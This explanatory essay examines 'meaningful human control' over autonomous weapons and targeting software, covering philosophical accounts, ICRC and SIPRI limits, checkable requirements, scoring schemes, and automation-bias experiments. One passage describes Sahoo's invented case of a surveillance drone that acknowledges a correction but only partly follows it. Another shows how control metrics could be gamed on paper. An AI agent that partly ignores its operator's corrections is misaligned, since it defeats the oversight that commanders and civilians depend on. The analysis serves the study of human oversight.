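Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, treated the weight of current practice as an open question. They started from two premises. People broadly regard a machine that applies force without any human control as unacceptable, and a person who presses "fire" on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, isn't in control in any substantive sense. They proposed four elements, which the invented airfield case helps to explain:

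| Element | What it requires | In the airfield case |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | The weapon behaves as expected within known limits, fails safely and makes sense to an ordinary user | Testers had no data on one make of weather radar |
| Accurate information | Users understand the intended outcome, the technology and the place where it will operate | Planners knew about the airfield but not about the gap in the data |
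| Timely action and possible intervention | A person starts the attack while the information is still relevant, and someone or something can interrupt it | The crew had no radio link, so only the time limit could end the flight |
| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for what they did or failed to do, including those who built the system | Engineers, planners and the launching officer each had a part |

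If Roff and Moyes are right, human control requires testing and auditing. A crew can't tell by looking at a munition how it will respond to an unfamiliar signal, so their prediction can be no better than the evidence testers give them. An officer may believe that an attack is under control when nobody has tested the software for the conditions it will meet. Accountability similarly depends on records.

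The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), also called testing in realistic and variable environments essential to meaningful control, together with adequate predictability and reliability. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) said that meaningful control requires effects that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible. But even thorough testing and perfect logs aren't sufficient, because a weapon with both can still attack something that no person has thought about.

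Predictability also depends on where and for how long people use the weapon. Moyes argued in a companion paper for Article 36 (2016) that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer operation reduces control. If the crew doubled each side of the munition's search area and let it fly for 40 minutes, they would have four times as much ground to check, and conditions there would have four times as long to change.

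Roff and Moyes interpret "timely intervention" broadly. It may take anything from picoseconds to days, and another system or process may carry it out, so a self-destruct timer could count. The element can therefore apply to fast weapons, but this means a person may exercise all of their control before launch. Roff and Moyes also leave open how much of each element is sufficient, which they regard as a political choice.

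### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this to systems made up of people and machines, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

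The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. An analyst could apply it by listing the reasons that should govern an attack, identifying facts that would change what the system should do given those reasons, and asking whether the system would behave differently if those facts held.

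For the radar-hunting munition, the reasons include destroying enemy air defences, sparing civilians and avoiding excessive harm. Three changes in the facts give these results:

- **The signal comes from a civilian weather radar.** The munition should pass over it. In the airfield case it gave the signal a score of 0.91 and attacked, so it failed to track the difference.
- **An enemy radar is next to a block of flats.** The munition senses radio signals and not buildings, so it dives anyway.
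- **A ceasefire begins three minutes after launch.** Nobody can tell the munition, so it continues searching.

The planners are also part of the system. If they check the area for flats and would cancel the launch if they found any, the planners and the munition together respond to the presence of flats, but only until launch. A truck-mounted radar travelling at 30 km/h could move 5 km during the ten-minute flight. The tracking condition is therefore a reason to prefer short flights over places that change slowly, even if the munition itself has no understanding of civilians.

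The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others could legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

On a lenient reading, one well-informed test engineer is enough to satisfy the condition in the airfield case. A planner who could have asked for the test report might also count as "in a position to understand". On a stricter reading, someone must have been able to connect the gap in the data with the airfield before launch, and nobody had the information to do so. The strict reading is more useful, since almost any competently engineered weapon would pass the lenient one.

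The tracing condition requires a person to have had the right understanding beforehand. It differs from traceability, which lets an investigator follow an outcome back through records. A complete audit file could prove both that a weapon was traceable and that the tracing condition failed.

Tracking also leaves open the hard question of whose reasons are relevant. A munition could carry out the wishes of a commander who does not care about civilians, so the moral reasons must include more than the user's intentions. IHL provides a minimum, although states disagree about how to apply it.

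### Control spread over the targeting process

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Merel Ekelhof complains that meaningful human control gained wide support although nobody knows what it means in practice. She objects to the search for one controlling operator and looks instead at how armed forces already control the use of force, through a targeting process involving many people.

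In NATO's version of that process, a commander sets objectives, and staff develop targets and match weapons to them. The commander then decides which attacks to make and assigns forces, a unit plans and carries out the mission, and staff assess the result. A pilot sent to drop a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates chosen days earlier may never see the target. Someone who examined only the pilot's part would find very little control, even if analysts, lawyers and a commander had studied the target at length.

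This describes military practice well and explains how the munition's crew could have substantial control without a radio link. The evidence for that control would be in the planning file as well as the weapon's interface, so an inspector who examines only the operator's screen may reach the wrong conclusion.

Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* takes the opposing view, arguing that because legal judgements depend on context, the main focus must be the user's control at the point of use, and human input at earlier stages can't substitute for it. Roff and Moyes want controls before, during and after hostilities, but they are stricter about rank than Ekelhof's approach might suggest, and don't accept a general's broad order as control over each tactical attack.

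Spreading control over more people doesn't guarantee that it works. In the airfield case no one person had both of the facts that mattered, and at Minab a large staff left an outdated label in place. Ekelhof's account must therefore also require that what people learn at one stage reaches someone who can still stop the attack. This becomes more important as software takes over parts of target development and weapon selection, because people may give as many approvals as before while doing much less of the thinking.

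### "Judgement" and "control"

The United States has long preferred "judgment" to "control". The main reason it gave in its 2018 paper to the Geneva group is that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still approve its recommendations by reflex, with hardly any judgment about the use of force. Conversely, a commander may think carefully about an attack and then launch a homing missile that nobody steers, which may hit the chosen target more reliably than a weapon under constant manual control.

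The argument is right about the problem with the person who fires when a light bulb comes on. But it also suits a government that wants to keep weapons it can't recall, because a requirement for judgement is easier to satisfy before launch than a requirement for control. Judgement by itself may also have no effect. If the officer learns four minutes into the flight that the airfield's weather radar is running, they can correctly conclude that the munition should not attack the radar, but they can't stop the munition.

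In Geneva in 2025, Pakistan's delegation distinguished judgement, which assesses whether an attack is lawful, from control, which is the power to act on that assessment. Moyes similarly wrote in 2016 that some form of control is necessary to act on the legal judgement IHL requires. On this view, a person needs both. For example, an operator with a working abort button but no information about the target area can stop the attack but has no basis for deciding whether to.

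The compromise wording in the Geneva drafts is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Australia, Brazil, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom were among its supporters in 2025, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* (2025) from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. Austria and Belgium also supported it but would have preferred the word "meaningful". The wording doesn't specify how much judgement or control a person needs, and delegates were still arguing about the order of the two nouns in September 2026.

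### The ICRC's limits on the task

The ICRC, which has a mandate to promote IHL, bases its approach to control on what a user must be able to foresee. Its December 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, starts from the fact that the user doesn't choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the strike. The user's legal judgement before activation therefore has to cover every strike the weapon might make, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC concludes that the user can make this judgement only under strict constraints that reduce the number of potential outcomes.

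It proposes a treaty that would:

- ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- ban those that people design or use to target humans directly;
- confine the rest to objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars;
- limit how long they operate, over what area and how many times they may strike;
- restrict them to situations without civilians or civilian objects;
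- require supervision and the ability to intervene as far as feasible, with a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism where it isn't.

The radar-hunting munition meets several of these conditions. An enemy air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, and the weapon makes one strike within ten minutes. It would need a self-destruct mechanism because it has no radio link. The civilian airfield inside its search area would rule out the launch, even if the classifier recognised most weather radars. If the target were a hotel that soldiers were temporarily occupying, the building could also become civilian again between launch and strike.

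A self-destruct timer doesn't end the user's duties. The ICRC says the rules on precautions may require a force to choose another weapon if it can feasibly use one that reduces civilian harm by letting a person intervene. A crew with both linked and unlinked munitions might therefore have to use the linked ones. An autonomous weapon's speed or design would not excuse the crew from a precaution that another weapon made possible.

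The requirement to explain effects is harder to apply. The ICRC considers weapons that use machine learning likely to be unpredictable, and is especially concerned about software that changes after activation. Freezing the munition's classifier prevents that change but doesn't ensure anyone can predict its response to a new signal. Good testing and documentation might be enough if "explain" means describing the sensors, target profile and known errors, but few learned systems would meet the requirement if it means explaining why the network gave one signal a score of 0.91.

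Under these limits, people exercise much of their control through decisions they make before launch, while still supervising the weapon where feasible. This makes the limits easier to build into a weapon than a general demand for control. But the paper expressly excludes decision-support systems, so the limits don't specify what an officer needs to know before accepting a program's recommendation, although Article 36's original list does.

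### Too vague to bind, or already law?

Critics have complained from the start that the phrase is too vague to bind anyone. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to solve the problem. Moyes answered that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague. He argued that states would have to specify the elements of control whichever word they chose, and he treated "meaningful" as a marker for that unfinished work.

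Law often uses standards that require judgement. Proportionality sets no number for "excessive" harm, but it specifies what a commander must compare, which the phrase "meaningful human control" does not do on its own. The objection that the phrase is too vague therefore succeeds against a treaty that contains nothing more. It has much less force against a text that lists information, time, predictability and the power to intervene, even if people still have to decide how much of each is enough.

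Roff and Moyes defend the phrase's openness, saying that advocates left the details unspecified to encourage conversation and agreement. There is some evidence that this worked. Amoroso and Tamburrini report in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that most delegations in Geneva stressed the importance of human control, including some that hadn't endorsed the phrase. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the draft. Delegations at the same session were still debating what the draft's wording on judgement and control meant.

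Ambiguity can help states begin negotiations, but it also lets them postpone deciding which weapons to allow. One government may support "control" because it expects a ban on weapons that nobody can recall, while another assumes that restricting a weapon to a mapped area is enough. They would still disagree about whether to allow a munition that stays within such an area but cannot be recalled.

Another group of critics says that existing IHL is sufficient. Britain was alone among 26 nations in taking this position at a 2013 UN Human Rights Council debate, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. Article 36 replied that, under the Ministry of Defence's own doctrine, IHL permits fully autonomous attacks. The NGO argued that if the government thought the law required human involvement, it would have to define that involvement to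 review a weapon properly. The ICRC adds that states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules, and that IHL doesn't hold all the answers.

A particular difficulty is that IHL requires people to make certain judgements about each "attack" but doesn't fix how large an area or how long a period one attack may cover. A force might launch 200 munitions over a province for a week and call the whole operation a single attack. One legal assessment would then cover events that the person making it could barely foresee. Roff and Moyes regard a requirement for human control as a way to stop forces from defining an attack so broadly. The ICRC avoids much of the problem by treating each instance in which a weapon selects and engages a target as a separate attack, though it acknowledges that others disagree.

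A more fundamental objection is that IHL regulates results and does not require control as such. If an autonomous munition harmed fewer civilians than a human crew, banning it for lack of control could lead to more deaths. This is a serious argument against a rigid rule, but its description of the law is only partly right. IHL forbids some outcomes, such as attacks directed at civilians, but its rules on precautions also govern how people plan and carry out attacks. Proportionality depends on the harm the attackers expected, so a reckless attack can be unlawful even if everyone survives.

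Those duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning human beings, so they support a legal requirement for human judgement. They give less support to a general requirement for control after launch, because the duty to cancel an attack applies only where cancelling is feasible, and armies have always used projectiles they could not call back. States that want to require a power to intervene where IHL does not would have to add that requirement.

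Pakistan defended such additions in 2026. Some delegations still objected that human control isn't in the existing text of IHL, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will. Pakistan replied that states should assess the proposed safeguards on their merits, not on whether the words had appeared in IHL before. A new rule is useful where the existing ones leave the answer open, as they do for a munition that its crew launched lawfully and can no longer stop.

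## Turning human control into requirements that can be checked

Someone must turn "meaningful human control" into checkable requirements before engineers can build to it or inspectors can fail a weapon for lacking it. A usable requirement specifies what to measure, how to measure it and what result counts as a pass. "The munition must destroy itself within ten minutes of launch" meets that standard, but "The operator must understand the situation" does not, because two honest inspectors could watch the same operator and disagree about whether the operator understood.

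The right requirement also depends on why people want a human involved. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, summarises the researcher Davidovic's warning that policies will stay aspirational unless they spell out the purposes, types and targets of human engagement. A force could prevent mistaken strikes without making anyone answer for them, or the reverse, because the first may require a better classifier and a smaller search area for the radar-hunting munition, while the second requires a named officer and a record.

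### The SIPRI and ICRC scheme

The most practical early attempt came from a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, start with what the user must be able to do. Users need reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and they must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force. Three kinds of measure help them do so, and each suggests checks for the munition:

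| Kind of measure | For the munition without a radio link | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon | Listed radar types, a mapped box, ten minutes, one strike, self-destruct | The settings as loaded, and test flights with a decoy just outside the box |
| Limits on the environment | Launch only where staff have looked for civilians and civilian transmitters | The date, source and coverage of that survey |
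| Human–machine interaction | Crew training before launch, but no supervision afterwards | Training results |

The measures can partly substitute for one another. If an enemy is likely to jam the radio link, a force has to rely more on narrow target types and fail-safe mechanisms. Boulanin and colleagues expect most situations to need all three kinds of measure. They accept that a weapon aimed at objects might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances, if the limits on the weapon and the environment make its effects certain enough. For weapons aimed at people, they think some form of live human involvement is probably always necessary, since a soldier can surrender at any moment.

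At a workshop in 2019, experts applied the scheme to fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They varied the surroundings, the targets and the sensors, and found that probably no single combination of measures suits every situation. The scheme therefore lists controls for a designer to consider but does not specify most of their values.

It does include one formula, from research by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke on how many people a robot needs:

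people = vehicles + payloads + 1 safety officer

One munition with one payload would need three people, and 20 such munitions would need 41. An inspector can check this by counting the people in the control room, but the count doesn't show what they understood. A force that buys swarms to save personnel is also unlikely to accept two operators per munition.

### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), a group at Delft University of Technology, started from philosophy. In *Meaningful human control*, they tried to turn the tracking and tracing conditions into four properties that engineers could design for. Their worked examples are self-driving cars and automated job interviews, but the properties also apply fairly easily to the munition.

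The first is an explicit "moral operational design domain", which covers where the system ought to operate as well as where it can. The munition can attack a radar beside a hospital, so its domain has to rule that out. Engineers know how to enforce some boundaries. Geofencing keeps a drone inside a map, and flight envelope protection stops a pilot from commanding a manoeuvre the aircraft can't safely make. Moral boundaries are harder to enforce. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention probabilistic guarantees on outcomes as a possible method but doubt that these would hold in real use. They expect the boundaries to stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and much of what is relevant is hard to measure.

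The second property is that people and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. The munition's crew may take "air-defence radar" to mean a radar that belongs to enemy air defences, while the classifier applies the label to any signal that sufficiently resembles certain training examples. In the airfield case, two technicians died because of this difference.

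Under the third, nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than authority. An inspector could list everything an officer must answer for, check that the orders grant the matching authority, and then test whether the officer can use it. A manager who merely signs off a program's hiring recommendations fails the last step, and so would an officer who merely signs off its recommended targets.

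The fourth property links the system's actions to human decisions in both directions. A reviewer should readily be able to trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it, and anyone making a morally significant decision should know at the time that they are responsible for it. A reviewer can easily test the backward link by picking ten past strikes and checking whether the records identify the people who set the limits. The forward link is harder to test because it depends on what the person knew, and a signature doesn't prove that they knew they were responsible.

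### Scores and what they reward

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the NATO-connected researchers Boardman and McNeish, divides human control into six dimensions: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree. A crew can change a munition's behaviour in advance by setting bounds, so the munition does not automatically score zero on the second dimension.

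NATO has not set a pass-fail threshold for these dimensions. Its Science and Technology Organization (STO) released a longer study on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). Nordic Defence Sector reports that the study identifies 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness, and stresses that no solution is universal. The STO also concluded from a symposium on human control in information warfare that researchers still need to develop robust evaluation metrics.

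Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, goes much further and proposes a live score for AI agents. The score combines six measures, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- how closely the agent's interpretation of an instruction matches the intended one;
- how much its behaviour changes after a correction;
- how far its beliefs differ from the operator's;
- how much of its allowance for irreversible actions remains;
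- how recently it synchronised with the operator;
- what share of a swarm still responds and behaves coherently.

The overall score is the lowest of the six. Below 0.6, agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they must enter a predefined safe state.

The measure for corrections is the most useful because it would show when a system acknowledges an order but only partly follows it. An ordinary log could miss this if it recorded only the acknowledgement. The measure divides the change in behaviour that occurred by the change the operator intended. In Sahoo's invented mission, a commander tells eight surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so it scores 0.4.

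Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would improve the score on the measure for beliefs, because an operator who accepts everything the agent reports will agree with it perfectly. A careless operator could do well on all six measures, since they track whether agents follow and agree with their operator. Sahoo illustrated the score with made-up numbers and did not test it on drones, so the thresholds still need calibration.

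*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) instead proposes a weighted score for how well a state can understand, predict, override and audit a system, and whether there is time to intervene. Override has the largest weight, 0.30. If the weights add up to 1, a weapon that nobody can override could still score 0.70 with perfect scores on the other measures. Under Sahoo's rule, a zero on any measure makes the total zero. The choice between an average and a minimum could therefore decide whether a munition without a radio link passes.

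The weights also lack good evidence. The paper cites a study by Verdiesen and Dignum in which military, foreign-policy, NGO and industry panels consistently chose oversight, predictability and accountability as important values. The study doesn't show how many points of auditability are worth one point of override, and the paper's search found no published weights for its five dimensions.

### The munition as a specification

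Limits on area are easier to connect with harm. Suppose civilian emitters, such as weather and harbour radars, occur at a density of 0.02 per square kilometre, and the munition has a 5% chance of attacking each one it meets. Both figures are invented. A box of 100 square kilometres contains two civilian emitters on average, so the expected number of wrongful attacks is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. If the emitters are scattered at random, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is:

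P = 1 − e^(−density × area × error rate)

| Search box | Average number of civilian emitters | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 2 | 9.5% |
| 25 km² | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 10 km² | 0.2 | 1.0% |

The formula can also be used to calculate the largest search area or error rate that keeps the risk within a chosen limit. If a government accepted a 1% chance, the crew could search about 10 square kilometres. To search the original box at the same risk, engineers would have to cut the error rate from 5% to 0.5%. Under the rule for failure-free trials, demonstrating the lower rate would take about 600 independent encounters with civilian emitters, compared with 59 for the 5% rate.

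The table assumes that the munition encounters every emitter in the box once, that each encounter carries an independent 5% risk of a wrongful attack, and that the munition doesn't strike a genuine target first. It also assumes that emitters are scattered at random, which is the most doubtful assumption because civilian radars cluster around ports and airports, which an enemy may also want to defend. If the box covered a port with ten civilian emitters, the chance of a wrongful attack would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, regardless of the average emitter density in the province. Planners should therefore use a count for the actual box where they can get one.

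How much a time limit reduces the risk depends on the sensor. In ten minutes at 50 metres per second, the munition flies 30 km. If it can detect signals only in a strip 2 km wide, it searches at most 60 square kilometres, which lowers the chance of a wrongful attack to 5.8%. A five-minute limit would lower it to 3%. If the receiver can pick up signals from the whole box at once, a shorter flight does not reduce the risk in this way.

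A longer flight may also bring the munition back to the same emitter. If it encountered each emitter three times, with an independent 5% risk each time, the chance for the large box would rise from 9.5% to about 25%. If the same signal always produced the same result, repeat encounters would leave the chance at 9.5%. The real figure probably lies between these two values.

The surroundings change too. Suppose one new civilian emitter switches on in the box every hour. During a ten-minute search, this raises the chance only to 10.3%, but a weapon that searched for 24 hours would encounter 26 emitters on average and have a 73% chance of attacking at least one.

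Limiting the munition to one strike does not make a first wrongful attack less likely. It removes the roughly 0.5% chance of two or more, a small gain for one flight over one box. The number of attacks matters more when a force launches many munitions. Twenty of them, each searching a separate box of 100 square kilometres, would make two wrongful attacks on average and have an 86% chance of making at least one. A limit on each munition does not cap the total across all of them, so the launch order needs its own limit.

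A specification based on these figures might require:

- a search box of at most 25 square kilometres;
- self-destruction after ten minutes or on leaving the box;
- no more than one strike per munition, and a maximum number of munitions per order;
- an error rate of at most 5% on civilian emitters that the developers have never seen;
- a survey less than a day old that finds no more than 0.02 civilian emitters per square kilometre.

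An inspector could fail a munition or a launch on any one of these requirements. Meeting them all would still leave roughly a 2.5% chance of a wrongful attack, and whether that is acceptable can't be calculated. That figure covers only mistaken identity, so planners still have to make the legal judgement about attacking a correctly identified radar beside a block of flats.

### Ninety recommendations an hour

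A program that recommends targets to officers has no search box to limit it, and the scarce resource is the officers' attention. If two reviewers split 90 nominations an hour, they have 2 × 3,600 / 90 = 80 seconds for each. At 600 an hour, they have 12 seconds. These figures assume that the reviewers take no breaks and that only one of them checks each nomination. If both must check every nomination, the times fall to 40 and 6 seconds.

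A person formally makes every decision in this arrangement, but Bode (2026) argued in remarks for the UN exchanges of June 2026 that having a human present doesn't by itself guarantee judgement and control. Boulanin and colleagues add that if the human only rubber-stamps a machine's choice, the system may really be an autonomous weapon. The Maven Smart System sends its recommendations through chain-of-command approval, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. More approvals don't necessarily help, however, because a second officer with 12 seconds and the same screen adds little to the first officer's review.

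At least five quantities could become requirements:

| Quantity | A form that an inspector could check | How a unit could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | At least five minutes on each file | Leave the file open and do something else |
| Independent information | At least one current source that the program did not use | Count two reports that rely on the same sensor |
| Rejection rate | Reviewers catch 90% of false nominations that inspectors plant | Plant only obvious ones |
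| Tested understanding | Reviewers predict the program's output in 18 of 20 new cases | Rehearse the answers |
| Authority to refuse | One refusal stops the attack, and no answer counts as a refusal | Move people who refuse often to other jobs |

A minimum review time has the clearest consequences for staffing. If each nomination required five minutes of review, two reviewers could handle at most 24 an hour. Handling 90 would take eight people, and handling 600 would take 50. The requirement works only if the queue can grow or the software slows down when nominations arrive in a burst. Otherwise, reviewers will meet the hourly average by rushing when they are busiest. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit based on contributions from 49 specialists, recommends limiting the overall speed of decision-making and cross-checking a system's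 output, but it does not specify numerical limits, which the people who apply it must set.

To cross-check a program's output, an officer needs information the program did not use. If the program nominated a school as a target because of an old database label, a fresh image would give the officer a check, but seeing the same label again would not. Inspectors could compare the program's inputs with what the officer opened, which would take a few minutes per case if the logs are good.

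The rejection rate means little on its own, though it is a tempting measure because every system can count it. The recogniser described earlier flagged 590 objects to find 95 lawful targets, so careful reviewers should reject about 84% of its flags. With a much better program, they might rightly reject 2%. A fixed quota would push them to approve bad nominations in the first case and reject good ones in the second.

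Planted cases avoid this problem because the inspector knows the right answer. Airport security services use them too, projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Sahoo's framework similarly sends agents small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders. A military version would need a reliable way to keep planted nominations from reaching real weapons. It would also need many cases, because someone who catches ten out of ten could still miss a quarter of them in the long run.

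The same caution applies to tests of understanding. Someone who can predict the program's output only 80% of the time still has about a 21% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 questions right. A longer test would measure people's understanding more accurately but take more time away from their work.

Authority to refuse a nomination depends partly on the software. An inspector can test this by pressing "refuse", or pressing nothing, and seeing whether the nomination goes ahead. Whether a junior officer will refuse during an offensive depends on what happened to the last person who refused. Inspectors would learn more about that from personnel records and confidential interviews than from the interface.

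### Why nobody has a complete specification

Calculation can't determine what rate of mistaken attacks is acceptable. IHL doesn't specify a percentage, and states have not agreed on one. A government that published a figure, such as 2.5%, would be stating publicly how often it was prepared to hit the wrong target. It would also have to decide whether an empty weather station counts the same as one with two technicians inside. Without a threshold, the area formula can be used to compare one box with another, but not to determine whether either is safe enough.

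The right values also vary with the surroundings, as the United States argued in Geneva in 2018. At a density of 0.0002 civilian emitters per square kilometre, the munition's large box would carry a risk of 0.1% instead of 9.5%. UNIDIR's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026) describes realistic situations, across several domains, in which forces could use autonomous weapons for targeting. Analysts can use these scenarios to test a proposed rule against many cases, and may also find that a single value quickly becomes unsuitable as circumstances change.

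Human control requirements can also be met only on paper. Geneva delegates have begun to speak of "nominal human control", which Boardman and McNeish describe as including a person mainly to satisfy policy or absorb the blame. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) suggests that time pressure and complexity may make military oversight more formal than meaningful. The AutoPractices Project therefore wants precise metrics instead of checklists. But people can game precise metrics too, and probably will if promotion or delivery depends on them. It is harder to game several measures at once. If a unit keeps each file open for five minutes but misses half the planted cases, the missed cases show that the time spent was not careful review.

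Understanding is particularly hard to measure because the inspector sees only an officer's answers. An officer may pass a test in a quiet classroom but fail it after ten hours on shift, and experiments on operators would have to test for this. A software update can also make last month's correct answer wrong. Officers' ratings of their own understanding are easy to collect, but they measure confidence.

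Requiring that a person be able to intervene creates a dilemma when communications fail. If a munition must stop whenever it loses its radio link, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it may continue, the crew loses control in conditions that are likely in war. Boardman and McNeish conclude that control set in advance may then be the only feasible kind, and that people must consider moral and legal contingencies beforehand. A requirement could state that the munition must satisfy every limit on area, time and target with the link switched off, and treat the link as an extra safeguard. This can be tested, but it would exclude weapons that are safe enough only while someone is watching.

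### Fixed limits or case-by-case judgement

Governments could respond to these difficulties by setting minimum limits anyway, or by leaving the measures to commanders and reviewers who know the situation.

Fixed limits are easier to enforce because someone outside the chain of command can check a maximum flight time before the weapon enters service, without having to reconstruct a commander's reasoning. The limit also stays the same when the war is going badly and there is pressure to loosen it. It can also protect the people who follow it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that people who can prove they met reasonable control obligations have a clear basis for settling who is accountable. Compliance with a written limit is much easier to prove than compliance with a general duty of care.

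The ICRC's proposed treaty limits are rules of this kind. The ICRC published its latest paper on such a treaty on 28 August (ICRC, 2026), and its 3 December blog post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), again calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A ban on a category of target needs no threshold, and the inspector only has to establish what the weapon is designed to attack. The ban also fits the more flexible scheme of SIPRI and the ICRC, who found that the other two kinds of measure were unlikely to be enough when the targets are people.

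Supporters of judgement reply that a fixed number can be too permissive in some cases and too strict in others. A limit of 25 square kilometres would permit the attack over the port, with its 40% risk, and forbid a search of 100 square kilometres of empty sea. Designers would also build up to the limit and stop considering its purpose. Boulanin and colleagues themselves warn that specifying criteria for human control in technical detail may be difficult, "and perhaps counterproductive". They prefer rules about types of weapon, circumstances of use and supervision.

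There is also a military objection in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which calls it paradoxical to pursue autonomous systems and then field them with little capacity to meet requirements for control. It proposes replacing "control" with "command". The new term may suit how officers think of subordinates, but a commander who can't predict a subordinate's behaviour isn't much better off than an operator who can't predict a munition's.

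Judging case by case how much human control is enough fits the facts but is hard to enforce, because the person who decides is usually the person who wants to launch the attack. Inspectors also have no standard to check against, as under the American and Russian positions in Geneva.

A rule could instead fix the permitted risk and let the search area vary. With a ceiling of 1%, the same munition could search about 10 square kilometres where there are 0.02 civilian emitters per square kilometre, and about 1,000 where there are 0.0002. This would address the complaint about the port and the empty sea. A commander would still have to judge everything the formula leaves out, such as who lives near the radar.

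But a risk ceiling shifts the dispute to its inputs. A planner who halves the estimated density of civilian emitters doubles the permitted area, and in a war nobody may have time to check the estimate. So the ceiling also needs fixed minimum requirements: settings that the crew can't exceed, a self-destruct timer, a dated survey, and a maximum area for any launch. That maximum will sometimes be stricter than necessary, but it will still apply if the survey has missed an airfield.

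## Whether human operators exercise the control they are given

A maximum search area limits a munition whether or not its crew is paying attention. Most requirements for decision-support systems, by contrast, depend on the assumption that an officer with the time, information and authority to reject a bad recommendation will do so. Psychologists have studied that assumption for decades, mainly with pilots and doctors, and a few teams have recently tested it on military tasks.

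Automation bias includes following wrong advice from software (an error of commission) and missing a problem because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). People also sometimes reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Teaching officers to distrust a program could therefore reduce automation bias but lead them to reject good advice.

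### Experiments with military tasks

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

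Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

Switching is not necessarily a mistake, however, because many participants had good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, hardly better than chance. They were also members of the public answering an online survey, with nothing at stake.

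Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. The researchers used a model to estimate how often people followed the advice when it was wrong, which was 8.3% of the time for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

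Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. The number of trials casts doubt on this, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was no reason to switch. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 easier rounds. The analysis covers 516 trials, nearly all of them. If it does include trials with matching advice, the 45% figure considerably overstates how often cadets rejected advice that could have helped them.

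The experiment measured only errors of commission. Errors of omission may have been more relevant at Minab, because some staff reportedly expected the software to flag old intelligence. The participants were also student cadets, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

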